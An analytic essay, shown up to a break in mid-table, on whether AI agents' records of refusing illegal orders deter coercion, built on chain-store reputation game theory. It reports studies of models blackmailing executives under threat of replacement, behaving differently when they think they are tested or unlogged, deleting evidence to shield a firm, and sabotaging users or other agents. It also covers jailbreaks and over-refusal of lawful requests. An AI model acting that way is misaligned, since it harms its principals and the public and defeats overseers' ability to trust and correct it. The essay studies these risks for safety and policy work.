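# Reputation for lawful refusal: whether the track records of AI agents and their developers deter coercion

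## What a reputation for lawful refusal is, and whom it is meant to deter

AI agents are software systems, mostly built on large language models, that carry out tasks on someone else's behalf. They read and send email, edit files, run programs and move money, and companies and governments have begun to give them work that clerks and analysts used to do. Sooner or later, someone will order an agent to do something illegal. A lawful refusal is an agent's refusal to carry out such an order, even when it comes from the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. An agent has a reputation for lawful refusal when the people who might give illegal orders expect it to refuse them. Such a reputation could deter these orders, since an official who is sure the agent will refuse may never give one.

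Suppose an official at a public agency faces an inquiry. She orders the AI agent that manages the agency's archive to delete emails that a records law requires the agency to keep. When the agent declines, she threatens to replace it with a more cooperative system by the end of the week. She is a coercer, which means anyone who uses threats, penalties or sustained pressure to make an agent or its developer give way. The case is awkward because she is also the agent's principal, and the agent ought to do as she says in every other matter.

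*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes tests of a closely parallel case, in which a chief executive orders an agent to delete company messages that contain evidence of fraud and violence. In one reply, the agent declined because the messages might be evidence of crimes. In another, it deleted them with no visible reasoning. In a third, it went through the evidence, noted the firm's exposure to criminal liability, and deleted the messages to protect the firm.

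### Agents that follow the law, and henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues in detail that an agent should refuse such an order. It calls on developers to design agents that are loyal to their principals, "but only within the bounds of the law". The law of agency has long applied the same principle to human agents, who owe obedience only to lawful instructions. The article proposes that AI agents obey the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, rather than every statute, and that they be allowed to run some legal risk where the law is unclear.

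The opposite of a law-following agent, in their terms, is an "AI henchman", which serves its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good. A henchman often behaves well, because it avoids crimes that are likely to come to light and embarrass its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. They compare it to the "bad man" of the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him. They contrast the bad man's view with the "internal point of view" of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, from which a legal rule is an obligation and more than a warning of sanctions. Whether an AI system can hold any point of view is contested, but they need only the weaker claim that developers can build one that acts as if it did.

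An agent that has refused twenty risky crimes may be law-following, or it may be a henchman that has not yet been asked to commit a crime worth the risk. The two have the same track record until the stakes rise. The game theory of reputation starts from the same ambiguity, between a committed type that refuses whatever the pressure and a pliable type that gives way once refusing would leave it worse off than complying.

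The four authors see the greatest danger in government. A head of state who wants to rule outside the law needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some may refuse. Human subordinates also have prosecution to fear, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. A government that replaced its staff with AI henchmen would remove both checks. The market might well supply them, because to the buyer every legal constraint in an agent is "a tax on the principal's goals".

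It is unclear what "illegal" means for an AI agent, because the law places duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, repeats a comparison from his essay with Ramakrishnan, that telling AIs to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to follow it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) likewise finds that AI systems do not currently count as legal actors. *Law-Following AI* proposes making them "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. Until a legislature does that, the article's working assumption is serviceable. It treats an agent's act as illegal if a human who did something similar would probably be breaking the law. Deleting the emails is illegal on that test, whether a human or an AI agent does it.

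### The objection that compliance may be a performance

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, the independent researcher Katalina Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal half of the proposal and doubts the technical half. She notes that Spanish and British law already recognise entities, such as investment funds, that have duties without being full legal persons. But she worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully under evaluation and differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which placed 16 models in simulated companies and gave them either a conflict of goals or a threat to their continued operation. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive, and explicit instructions against such behaviour only partly reduced it. In a separate study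 of 25 models, researchers varied whether the model classified its situation as a test or as real use, and five models were measurably more willing to produce harmful output in one condition than in the other. These were artificial stress tests on models that developers have since superseded, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Whatever the rates, the results illustrate that good conduct in a test may not carry over to use.

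O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan had already conceded much of this. They ask how anyone can be sure that an agent will follow the law as faithfully unwatched as watched, and whether a secret phrase might switch the constraint off. They reply that agents need some constraint beyond the user's wishes in any case, and that the law is more legitimate and more legible than the values of a developer's staff. Because the constraint may fail, they want the government to prove that an agent follows the law before deploying it. Hernandez Delgado responds that a single clearance before release is the weak point, since standard tests can miss rare failures. She would add repeated testing, monitoring during use, and logs of refusals for auditors to read.

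She seems to be right about this, and the logs she asks for are in effect a track record. A history of refusals in real work, under real pressure, is a kind of evidence that no test before release can provide. Her objection still partly applies, because an agent that behaves well only when someone is watching would have an excellent record if the record covered only those occasions.

### Why a coercer might expect refusal

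The official with the emails might have any of three reasons to expect the agent to refuse, and only one involves reputation.

The agent may be unable to comply. If the archive gives it no permission to delete anything, threatening it is pointless, whatever its dispositions. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose work the law-following proposal draws on, calls this kind of constraint "architecture"; a speed bump is the standard example.

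Or the official may know how the agent was designed. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a rule against illegal activity. A developer could also publish the results of law-following tests, and *Law-Following AI* suggests "agent IDs" that would attest to a minimum score. Officials can form expectations from such documents and tests as soon as the agent is deployed.

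Finally, the agent may have refused before, and the official may have heard about it. The track record is the observable history of requests, refusals and failures to refuse. The reputation is what observers believe, given that record, about how the agent or its developer will act next. A coercer who has seen only part of the record, or who thinks that last month's update changed the model, may draw a conclusion that the full history would not support. Deterrence occurs when a coercer decides not to try because they expect refusal. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI agent's record of refusals deters anyone, so the case for deterrence relies on theory and on analogies with people and firms.

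A reputation for refusal also depends on which acts are recorded as refusals. The LessWrong post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) separates plain refusals from cases in which an agent locks users out of their own systems or writes memory files to stop other agents from finishing the task. An agent that declines to delete the emails and says so has refused. If it also changed the official's password, it would have attacked her. Reporting to the authorities, as proposed in one of the replies in the deletion tests, also goes beyond refusal. If the record were full of such acts, principals would avoid the agent for fear of what it might do to them, even if their orders were lawful.

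### Where the pressure falls

A coercer can pressure the running agent, the operator who configures it, or the developer who trains the next version. A track record matters differently for each.

The obvious ways to coerce a running agent are to threaten it and to keep trying. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan hold that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment, yet in the Anthropic experiments the threat of replacement alone sometimes led to deception and harmful acts. A threat can evidently change what a model does, though not reliably in the way the coercer wants. A record of refusals under threat could well discourage further threats, because each one puts an illegal order, and the pressure behind it, into a log that an inspector may later read.

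Repeated attempts are much harder to discourage. Rewording a request takes a minute, and one success is enough. If an agent refuses 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63 per cent. A determined official could see that record as a reason to keep asking. It would deter her only if each attempt carried some risk, such as an alert to the agency's lawyers.

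The operator writes the agent's standing instructions, sets its permissions and chooses which model to run. The agent's record doesn't show whether the operator will yield, and a strong record may lead the coercer to pressure the operator instead. In the opening case, if a compliant substitute is available, an official who expects the agent to refuse can replace it without bothering to threaten it. Moving to another model, vendor or method with the same aim is called displacement. An agent's reputation can stop the deletion itself only where the alternatives are also likely to refuse, or are slow or expensive to bring in. The law-following proposal would address this with a rule barring agents that fail the test from sensitive government work.

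The developer controls retraining, and a model has no lawful way to decline it, so a model's past refusals give a coercer no reason to expect that the next version will refuse as well. The developer's own record of giving in or holding out matters instead. Penalties against a company, such as a lost contract or unfavorable regulation, also have drawbacks for the coercer, so there is less reason to impose them on a firm known to hold out. A developer's record could therefore discourage penalties and the retraining they are meant to force, which no single model's record could do.

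### Illegal requests and requests that only a policy forbids

Developers also train models to refuse lawful requests. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator refused to draw a "white couple" while it drew couples of other races, which persuaded many critics that developers were imposing their own politics on users. Some refusals of this kind concern more serious matters. In its 2026 dispute with the US Department of War, Anthropic declined to support AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans even where, as the newsletter essay *When the Algorithm Says No* observes, agencies may lawfully buy some of the underlying data.

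A coercer who wants a crime committed has to keep the demand secret, so a refusal that leaves a trace is dangerous to her. If she wants a lawful service that a company's policy forbids, she can press for it openly, through procurement rules, newspapers and the courts, and can argue with some justification that no one elected a private firm to decide the matter. A record of resisting open pressure is therefore at best indirect evidence of resistance to secret demands for crimes.

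Much of the observable evidence mixes refusals based on the law with refusals based on the developer's policy. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a forum post, reports tests of agents in scenarios that breach EU law and compares those scenarios with the developers' usage policies. No policy unambiguously allowed any of the scenarios, so nearly every refusal could have had either basis, and the models mostly did not refuse. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that safety-trained models routinely decline to help users get around rules even when the rules are deeply unjust or absurd, or come from an illegitimate authority. Such a model may be reacting to the appearance of rule-breaking rather than to the law. If so, the official could get her emails deleted by describing the job as a routine clean-up under the retention schedule.

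She might also produce a legal opinion stating that the emails are not records at all. In the US executive branch such an opinion can be binding, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether an agent there could refuse to follow it. As one option, the article considers having the agent predict what a court would decide, assuming that the judge has not been bribed and no evidence has gone missing. Even if an agent has refused every request to commit an obvious crime, she may still have little idea how it will respond to a legal opinion.

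## The Kreps–Wilson model applied to an AI agent under pressure

### Selten's chain store

The game theory closest to the official's case began in 1978, when the economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns and, in each town, one local rival that might open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and everyone sees each decision and the chain's response. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) gives the game's payoffs. If a rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 from some other use of its money. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war, both earn nothing.

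Most people would advise the chain to fight. If fighting the first seven entrants scares off the next nine, those nine towns bring in 45, already more than the 40 the chain would earn by sharing all 20 markets.

Selten showed that perfectly rational players would never get that far. In the 20th and last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival foresees this and enters. In the 19th town, a price war cannot change what will happen in the 20th, so the chain shares again and the rival enters again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and the clash between its result and common sense is the chain-store paradox. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that, by this logic, even a rival that had watched the chain fight every previous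 entrant would expect it to share the market.

The same would hold for the archive agent. If every coercer were certain that the agent gives way when refusing would leave it worse off, the official could learn nothing from a hundred past refusals about whether it would refuse again. A track record can deter only when coercers are unsure what kind of agent they face.

### A small chance of a committed type

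Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) added that uncertainty to Selten's game. The entrants start by assigning some probability, possibly tiny, to the chain preferring fighting to sharing. Kreps and Wilson call such a chain "strong" and the ordinary kind "weak". In the AI case, the strong chain is the committed type of agent and the weak chain is the pliable type. The entrants are coercers, who enter by applying pressure. The agent fights by refusing and acquiesces by breaking the law.

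Suppose a coercer gains G if the agent complies and loses L if it refuses. L might be the embarrassment of a log entry or the risk that the agency's lawyers hear of the order. Dividing both amounts by G + L turns the gain into b = G/(G + L) and the loss into 1 − b, where b lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the gain is large relative to the loss. The payoffs are then as follows.

| What happens | Coercer | Pliable agent | Committed agent |
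|---|---|---|---|
| The coercer stays away | 0 | a | a |
| The coercer tries and the agent complies | b | 0 | −1 |
| The coercer tries and the agent refuses | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

The basic model assumes that a, the value of being left alone, is greater than 1, the loss from a refusal. With only one coercer, a pliable agent always complies, and the coercer tries whenever she believes that the chance of refusal is below b.

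With more coercers to come, a pliable agent has a reason to refuse, because compliance would expose it. Let n be the number of coercers left, including the one now deciding, and let p be the current belief that the agent is committed. In equilibrium, the players behave like this:

- The committed type always refuses.
- The pliable type complies with the last coercer. Before that, it refuses for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it refuses with probability p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹) and otherwise complies.
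- The coercer stays away if p is above bⁿ and tries if p is below it. If the two are exactly equal, she stays away with probability 1/a.
- If nobody tries, p stays the same. A refusal raises p to bⁿ⁻¹, or leaves it alone if it was already higher. A single act of compliance sends p to zero for good.

The pliable type has to randomise when p is low. If it always refused, a refusal would carry no information and the next coercer would try anyway. If it always complied, one refusal would prove an agent committed, and a pliable agent would then want to refuse. The fraction in the list makes the overall chance of refusal p/bⁿ⁻¹. The coercer compares that chance with b, so the threshold for p is bⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a refusal then raises the believed probability of commitment to exactly bⁿ⁻¹. At that level the next coercer is indifferent and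 stays away with probability 1/a. Her staying away is worth a to the agent, so its expected gain is 1, which equals what it loses by refusing.

Suppose that three coercers are left, the belief is 0.1, and b = 0.5, which means that each coercer stands to gain as much as she might lose. The belief is below the threshold of 0.5³ = 0.125, so the first coercer tries. A pliable agent refuses her with probability 1/3. Counting both types, the chance of refusal is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, low enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If the agent complies, everyone knows that it is pliable, and the other two coercers try and succeed. If it refuses, the belief rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

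The second coercer's threshold is also 0.25, so she is indifferent between trying and staying away. If she tries, a pliable agent again refuses with probability 1/3, and a second refusal raises the belief to 0.5, where the last coercer is also indifferent. If she stays away, the belief remains at 0.25, the last coercer tries, and a pliable agent gives in.

But with four coercers left, the threshold is 0.0625, and the first would not have tried. Kreps and Wilson point out that even if entrants see only one chance in a thousand that the chain likes to fight, they stay out as long as more than ten of them remain.

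In those early rounds nobody tries to coerce the agent, so it has no track record of refusals. Coercers stay away because they can work out that even a pliable agent would refuse at this stage. They are deterred by the agent's known stake in its future, combined with their slight suspicion that it may be committed to refusing. Actual refusals matter only later, when few coercers are left, or when someone tests the agent for reasons outside the basic model.

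Milgrom and Roberts built a version in which such tests happen. Their entrants think it possible that the incumbent follows a mechanical rule, either to fight every time or to share every time. Otherwise, the incumbent weighs costs and benefits, and the entrants do not know how much a fight would cost it. Entrants also differ in how good their alternatives to entering are. Because the incumbent might be one that always shares, entrants have reason to test it early, and a single fight rules that possibility out. A newly deployed agent with no history could be tested early for the same reason. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, so a firm will pay more for one when it faces more future entrants or less delay between them.

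An entrant can be deterred even if she is certain that the incumbent would rather share the market. In an example from Kreps and Wilson's appendix, an incumbent faces two rivals in turn and does not know whether the second realises that it would rather share. The first rival knows everything. If she enters, the incumbent still fights her. Fighting lowers its payoff by 0.2 but gives it an even chance of scaring off the second rival and earning 1. Its expected net gain is 0.3, so the first rival stays out. An official who has learned that an AI agent is pliable may therefore hold back if she expects it to refuse her in order to impress others.

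### When attempts are cheap

These results depend heavily on b. In the examples so far, the coercer loses as much from a refusal as she would gain from compliance, but often she loses far less. If nobody reads the log, the official loses little more than the minute she needs to reword her order. The table shows how the threshold changes as the loss shrinks.

| b | Coercer's gain compared with her loss | Belief needed to deter with ten coercers left | Coercers who must remain for a belief of 0.1 to deter |
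|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | equal | 0.001 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 times as large | 0.35 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 99 times as large | 0.90 | 230 |

At b = 0.99 the agent would need to have convinced coercers almost completely before the first of ten stayed away, whereas at b = 0.5 a faint suspicion would be enough. The difference between the bottom two rows corresponds to raising the loss from about 1 per cent of the gain to about 11 per cent. An automatic alert to a compliance officer could plausibly achieve that, and it would lower the required belief from 0.90 to 0.35 without adding any refusals to the record.

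The n that supports deterrence counts separate occasions on which someone may want a crime committed, so an official's repeated rewordings of one request don't add to it. Kreps and Wilson note that one entrant with N chances to enter leads to the same equilibrium as N entrants with one chance each. Because the threshold falls as n rises, counting a thousand rewordings at b = 0.99 would lower it to about 0.00004, and the official's persistence would appear to help the agent. But in their game every entry is a separate contest with its own prize, while the rewordings all aim at one deletion. Once the emails are gone, the agent's reputation has nothing left to protect in that matter. Easy rewording enters the model as a low L instead.

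The agent must also care about those later occasions. A pliable type gives in at the first attempt if it values each round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the one before. With a = 2, this happens when it values the next round at less than a third of the present one. The threshold is then b, however many coercers remain. Among such agents, a record of refusal is rare but very informative, because pliable types never refuse and a single refusal therefore proves that an agent is committed.

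### What an AI agent's record is evidence of

An agent that keeps no memory between tasks and gains nothing from a good reputation may not value later rounds, or even reason about them. In the Kreps–Wilson model, the pliable type knows how many coercers are left and what they believe, and it randomises with exactly the right probability. A version of an AI model is a fixed set of trained weights and is not guaranteed to do any of this. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs penalties for AI sellers in online markets, makes the general point that a language model responds to the wording of a prompt, and that an incentive rule tuned against a perfectly rational seller may not change its behaviour.

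One set of simulations had mixed results. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put language models on both sides of markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic does. Among sellers instructed to care about overall efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and the sale of inadequate services, but it increased the sale of unnecessary ones. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonesty, because the AI buyers did not punish it. None of these sellers was ordered to commit a crime, so the simulations provide evidence about whether models react to reputation as the theory assumes, but almost none about lawful refusal.

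If the agent does not calculate strategically, the coercer has the simpler task of forecasting the behaviour of a fixed policy. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed a similar approach to Selten's game. Each player would assign probabilities to every later move by the others and choose accordingly, without assuming that they play an equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson objected that the probabilities would be ad hoc. The objection has less force against a fixed set of weights, because observers can measure its refusal rate on a given kind of request.

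Suppose the official initially considers every value of that rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k refusals in k comparable attempts, her probability that the next attempt will also fail is (k + 1)/(k + 2). One refusal is enough to deter her at b = 0.5, nine at b = 0.9, and 99 at b = 0.99. All of the deterrence here comes from the record, whereas in the strategic model most of it came before there was any record.

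In the strategic model, one act of compliance exposes the agent and destroys its reputation. For a fixed policy, one compliance after 99 refusals would lower the forecast of refusal only from about 0.990 to 0.980. The coercer would still stay away at b = 0.5 or 0.9, but at 0.99 she would return. A fixed policy also does not weaken towards the end of the game, unlike a pliable type, which does so when its last coercer arrives.

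Forecasting from an agent's record is less reliable when the past cases are not comparable to the new one. An agent that has refused 99 requests to falsify expense claims may behave differently when a minister orders it to destroy evidence. This could happen without any strategy, because the model may respond differently to an unfamiliar input. A coercer with access to the same model can also test her order in private and learn more than the public record shows, which no entrant could do with a chain store.

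### Models that respond to being watched

Some models seem to fall between the two accounts, such as the five Hernandez Delgado mentions, which behaved differently depending on whether they thought the situation was a test. Suppose a model refuses every illegal order when the situation looks monitored, but only one in five when it does not. Its weights are fixed, and it need not be planning anything. Yet a coercer who relied on a log of monitored cases would overestimate the chance that the model would refuse her.

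A better-informed coercer would try to make the situation look unmonitored, for example by telling the agent that logging is off. If the trick works, the chance of refusal falls to 0.2, and she attempts coercion at any b above 0.2. Auditors can respond by checking how agents behave in settings that look unmonitored. Deterrence would then depend on whether the public record covered such settings and whether coercers knew it did.

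A pliable player that does calculate has a similar weakness. In the Kreps–Wilson game everyone sees every move, and a refusal is worth the immediate loss only if later entrants see it. If the official can give her order in complete secrecy, neither refusing nor complying affects the agent's reputation. The game is then a single round, and she compares p with b. Reputation in this sense gives little protection against the secret orders that a criminal coercer prefers, unless she believes they may be exposed.

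### The developer as the strategic player

The developer fits the calculating role much better than the agent does. It remembers earlier disputes, expects later ones, has customers who care about its conduct, and chooses how to train the next version. A pliable developer might well refuse one government to deter others from making demands. Pressuring a company is also riskier than rewording a prompt. A minister who demands a more obedient model and fails may face bad press, a lawsuit and a broken contract, so L is higher and b lower. The Kreps–Wilson model therefore predicts more deterrence for demands on a developer than for private attempts on a running agent.

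Coercers may learn from test results and former employees as well as from past disputes. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) adds such outside evidence to the chain-store game as a new public signal about the incumbent's type in each period. The signals tend to wear down an ordinary incumbent's reputation over time, but its incentive to protect what remains may be strong enough to deter entry even if its reputation starts low. Deterrence is stronger in the early periods, when more of the future is at stake.

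A developer can also try to escape a bad reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), on markets in which AI agents trade, considers an owner that exploits an agent's good reputation for one large payoff and then returns under a new identity. In the Kreps–Wilson game, an act of compliance stays on the player's record permanently. A developer that can relaunch under another brand loses less by complying, so a pliable type has less reason to refuse.

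A deeper difficulty is that Kreps and Wilson take the existence of the committed type for granted. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might have bound itself in advance, and Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational firm would choose to do so. In their model, the tough incumbent picks a binding plan for all markets, and outsiders receive a report of the plan that is wrong on rare occasions. Reputation then fails completely, and every rival enters without a fight.

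Their proof, applied here to a developer, works by contradiction. Outsiders know which plan a tough developer would pick in equilibrium, so they attribute any surprising report to error. The developer could therefore drop a refusal from its plan without being found out in advance. If there were any chance that the last coercer it plans to refuse would try, refusing her would hurt the developer and deter nobody after her, so the developer would drop that refusal. She must therefore be staying away. But pliable developers have copied the tough ones in every earlier round, so she has learned nothing since the start, and her initial belief that the developer is tough is too weak to keep her away. This is a contradiction, so the plan contains no refusals.

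This is a serious result for any developer that trains its models to refuse only to deter coercion. It applies less strongly if some developers would train for refusal anyway, for example because they fear prosecution or because their staff would otherwise leave. Those developers are committed in the original sense, and pliable ones can again benefit from imitating them. The result also wouldn't hold if outsiders could verify the training perfectly. Adolph and Wolfstetter add that they exclude plans with a random element, which might preserve some value for commitment.

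The order of moves is also debatable. In Selten's story the chain responds after the rival enters, but a developer trains a model before any coercer decides whether to pressure it. Trockel modelled each town in that order: the chain chooses its response first, and the rival decides whether to enter without seeing it. Deterrence is then one of two equilibria, even if everyone knows the chain's payoffs, and a run of past fights can lead later rivals to expect the chain to fight. Trockel was dissatisfied with the 1982 solutions because they change what the players know instead of solving Selten's puzzle as posed.

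His model and that of Adolph and Wolfstetter give opposite answers partly because they make different assumptions about how outsiders interpret surprises. The later paper assumes that any departure from the tough type's plan permanently marks a player as weak. Neither assumption is obviously right for ministers and AI companies. Kreps and Wilson concede that their own result also depends on the initial uncertainty the analyst assumes, and that game theory offers no guidance on how to choose it. For AI agents, the size of p is therefore an empirical question, and no one appears to have measured it among officials or others who might give an illegal order.

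### Coercers with reputations of their own

A coercer can also have a reputation. Kreps and Wilson analyse a second game in which a single entrant meets the same monopolist repeatedly and may be a type that profits from entering even when the monopolist is sure to fight. In the AI case, this entrant corresponds to a relentless coercer, who keeps trying even when the agent is sure to refuse. Let q be the believed probability that she is relentless. An ordinary coercer can imitate her by pressing on after each refusal, while a pliable agent or developer imitates a committed one by continuing to refuse. Both lose a little in every round, and each hopes the other will give in first. If either is bluffing, one of them eventually gives in.

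In the continuous-time version of this game, the two sides are evenly matched when q = pᶜ, where c = b/((1 − b)a). With a = 2 and b = 0.5, c is 0.5, so a 10 per cent belief that the agent is committed (p) balances a belief of about 32 per cent that the coercer is relentless (q). If q is only 20 per cent, the chance that the coercer never starts is about 37 per cent. She can wear the agent down much more easily when she has little to lose by trying. If b is 0.9, for example, c rises to 4.5, and a belief of about 0.003 per cent that she is relentless balances the same 10 per cent.

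Being relentless is different from punishing refusal. An official who replaces an agent for refusing must do without a working system for a while, and a government that cancels a contract loses the service. Such punishment is closer to Selten's original story with the roles reversed. The coercer is the chain store, the agents or developers that might defy her are the rivals, and carrying out the threat is the price war. If she expects to make many more demands, she has a reason to punish the first refusal even if doing so hurts her, so that the next developer gives in. A slight suspicion that she likes to punish may be enough to make the threat work.

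When a developer known for refusing meets a government known for punishing, each has a reason to put more into the dispute than it is worth. The developer's record could discourage the government from making a threat, but once the government has threatened it publicly, the same record gives both sides more to lose by backing down.

Much depends on whether the coercer expects to come back. Kreps and Wilson compare the long contest with one in which a monopolist meets a series of identical entrants, each of whom plays once. In the second contest, an ordinary entrant nearly always stays out at the start, because the benefit of looking relentless would go to other entrants. An official who will need the archive agent only once has little reason to build a reputation for persistence, while a defence ministry that buys from the same few developers for decades has a strong reason to.

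Machines could also help the coercer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a commitment as credible when others believe the actor will carry it out, and notes that AI agents might be used to make such commitments. An agent that no one can talk out of obeying the law would be a useful example. But a government could also automate its threats with a system that cancels contracts when a supplier refuses, and the report warns that such commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship. If neither side can call off its own machine, both suffer the full losses from the conflict.

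### Deterrence and displacement

The value of deterring a coercer from giving illegal orders depends on where the coercer goes next, whereas it makes no difference to the chain store where a deterred rival invests instead. Milgrom and Roberts include the rival's alternatives in their model, but only as a reason to stay out of the store's market. A fight doesn't have to ruin a rival to deter entry, as long as it makes entry less profitable than those alternatives, so better alternatives mean fewer entries.

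They calculate an upper limit on the number of entries. Suppose that even the rival with the worst alternative could earn 75 per cent of what unopposed entry would bring, and that the chance of the incumbent being mechanically aggressive is about one in a thousand. An incumbent that always fights would then face at most four entries, however many potential rivals there were. If the chance were one in a million, it would face at most nine. If compliant systems were readily available, an AI agent could likewise gain a strong reputation after a few refusals, but the crimes would go ahead on those other systems.

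To add the effect to the Kreps–Wilson threshold, let D be what the coercer can get by another route. If she must choose between that route and this agent, b becomes (G − D)/(G + L). With G = 99 and L = 1, b is 0.99 when she has no alternative and 0.19 when D is 80. With D at 80, ten coercers would stay away at almost any belief above zero.

But she can usually try this agent first and go elsewhere if it refuses. Then b is (G − D)/(G − D + L), or 0.95 in the same example, and the belief needed to deter the first of ten coercers is about 0.60. A good substitute protects the agent from pressure only when asking the agent first would stop her from using the substitute, for instance by alerting someone. Either way, she may still get the emails deleted, so a fall in illegal orders in one agent's log is poor evidence that fewer people are getting such orders carried out.

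Displacement also changes what a pliable developer gains by refusing. The chain store profits when a rival stays away, but a coercer who takes her illegal order to another vendor may take her lawful business too. The value of being left alone, a, is then smaller and may be negative. Kreps and Wilson found that their result broadly holds for values of a between 0 and 1, provided enough entrants remain. If a is zero or negative, a pliable developer has no reason to imitate a committed one, so it complies. Only committed developers would then refuse, which would make a refusal convincing evidence of commitment but would also show coercers which developers are pliable.

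If most available agents refused, D would fall to whatever the official could achieve by deleting the emails herself or finding a willing clerk, who could be prosecuted. More crimes would depend on whether the agents kept refusing. But b would rise again, because she would have less to lose by trying an agent first. Each agent could therefore face more pressure than it would if it were the only one refusing. The agents could withstand that pressure only if officials believed much more strongly that they were committed, or faced worse consequences for asking.

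## How jailbreaks and noisy records weaken a reputation in theory

In the Kreps–Wilson game, one act of compliance permanently destroys a reputation, because the committed type never complies. AI agents are less reliable, since even a well-trained model may occasionally give in to a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. If coercers know this, a single failure doesn't prove to them that an agent is pliable, but it still damages the agent's reputation. The amount of damage depends on how often well-trained and pliable agents each fail.

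### One failure and twenty refusals

Suppose that robust models yield to 1 per cent of illegal requests and fragile models to 20 per cent. The official who wants her emails deleted is 90 per cent sure that the archive agent runs on a robust model, but then she hears that it has yielded to someone else. The chance that a model is robust and yields to a given request is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the chance that it is fragile and yields is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the model is robust falls to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.02), or about 31 per cent.

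Refusals repair the damage slowly. The failure divided the odds that the model is robust by 20, but each refusal multiplies them by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, because fragile models also refuse most of the time. Her belief returns to where it started after about 14 further refusals of independent requests, and reaches about 0.97 after 20.

She tries if she thinks the chance of refusal is below a threshold, b, which rises with her gain relative to her loss. Before the failure she expected a refusal 97 per cent of the time, and afterwards 86 per cent. If b is 0.9, the failure leads her to try again. If b is 0.5, she is still deterred, since even a model she knew to be fragile would refuse too often. If b is above 0.99, she would try even a model she knew to be robust, so no track record can deter her.

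The repair can also stall. At b = 0.9, five refusals raise the belief to about 0.57 and the expected chance of refusal to just over 90 per cent. Coercers like her then stop trying, so the record stops growing and the belief stays at about 0.57. The other 15 refusals would require attempts by others, such as safety testers or coercers with more to gain.

### What a patient player can still count on

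The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved two theorems on how much a reputation is worth, one without noise and one with it. Their 1989 theorem, the one without noise, covers a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees every past action. If the opponents give some probability, however small, to the player being a type that always takes a particular action, and the player is patient enough, it earns on average nearly as much as if it could publicly bind itself to that action. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

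Manea (2016) outlines the proof in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides. A player who always imitates the committed type will meet only a limited number of opponents who don't respond as they would to that type. In the coercion game, a coercer tries only if she puts the chance of refusal at b or less, so a refusal multiplies the believed probability of commitment by at least 1/b. That probability can't exceed 1, which limits the number of attempts. If the probability starts at 0.1, an agent that always refuses will face at most three attempts at b = 0.5, 21 at b = 0.9 and 229 at b = 0.99, even if there is no last coercer.

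This argument doesn't cover a committed type that sometimes lapses, because a lapse is then only a noisy sign of who is playing. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) covers that case, provided that what observers see statistically identifies the player's strategy. For example, an agent that fails 20 per cent of the time must leave a visibly different record from one that fails 1 per cent of the time. Under this condition, except at some special payoff values, the player's equilibrium payoff approaches the most it could earn by publicly committing to any strategy as the player becomes more patient. A patient developer can therefore benefit from a reputation for refusal even if its models occasionally fail.

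The theorem doesn't conflict with Adolph and Wolfstetter's result because the two rest on different assumptions. The theorem takes the committed type as given, while their tough firm calculates which plan to choose. In their model, the noise also obscures the plan rather than the actions.

The identification condition may be hard to meet. An official who gets a model to delete her emails has good reason to keep quiet about it. If most successful coercers keep quiet, a fragile model's public record could look much like a robust one's, and the theorem's guarantee would be much weaker.

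### Why a pliable developer's reputation fades

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that even where the 1992 guarantee holds, the reputation behind it doesn't last. They illustrate the result with an abstract game whose payoffs fit a developer that must keep spending money on safeguards. In the table, the developer's payoff comes first.

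| | Coercer stays away | Coercer tries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer maintains the safeguards | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer lets them slip | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

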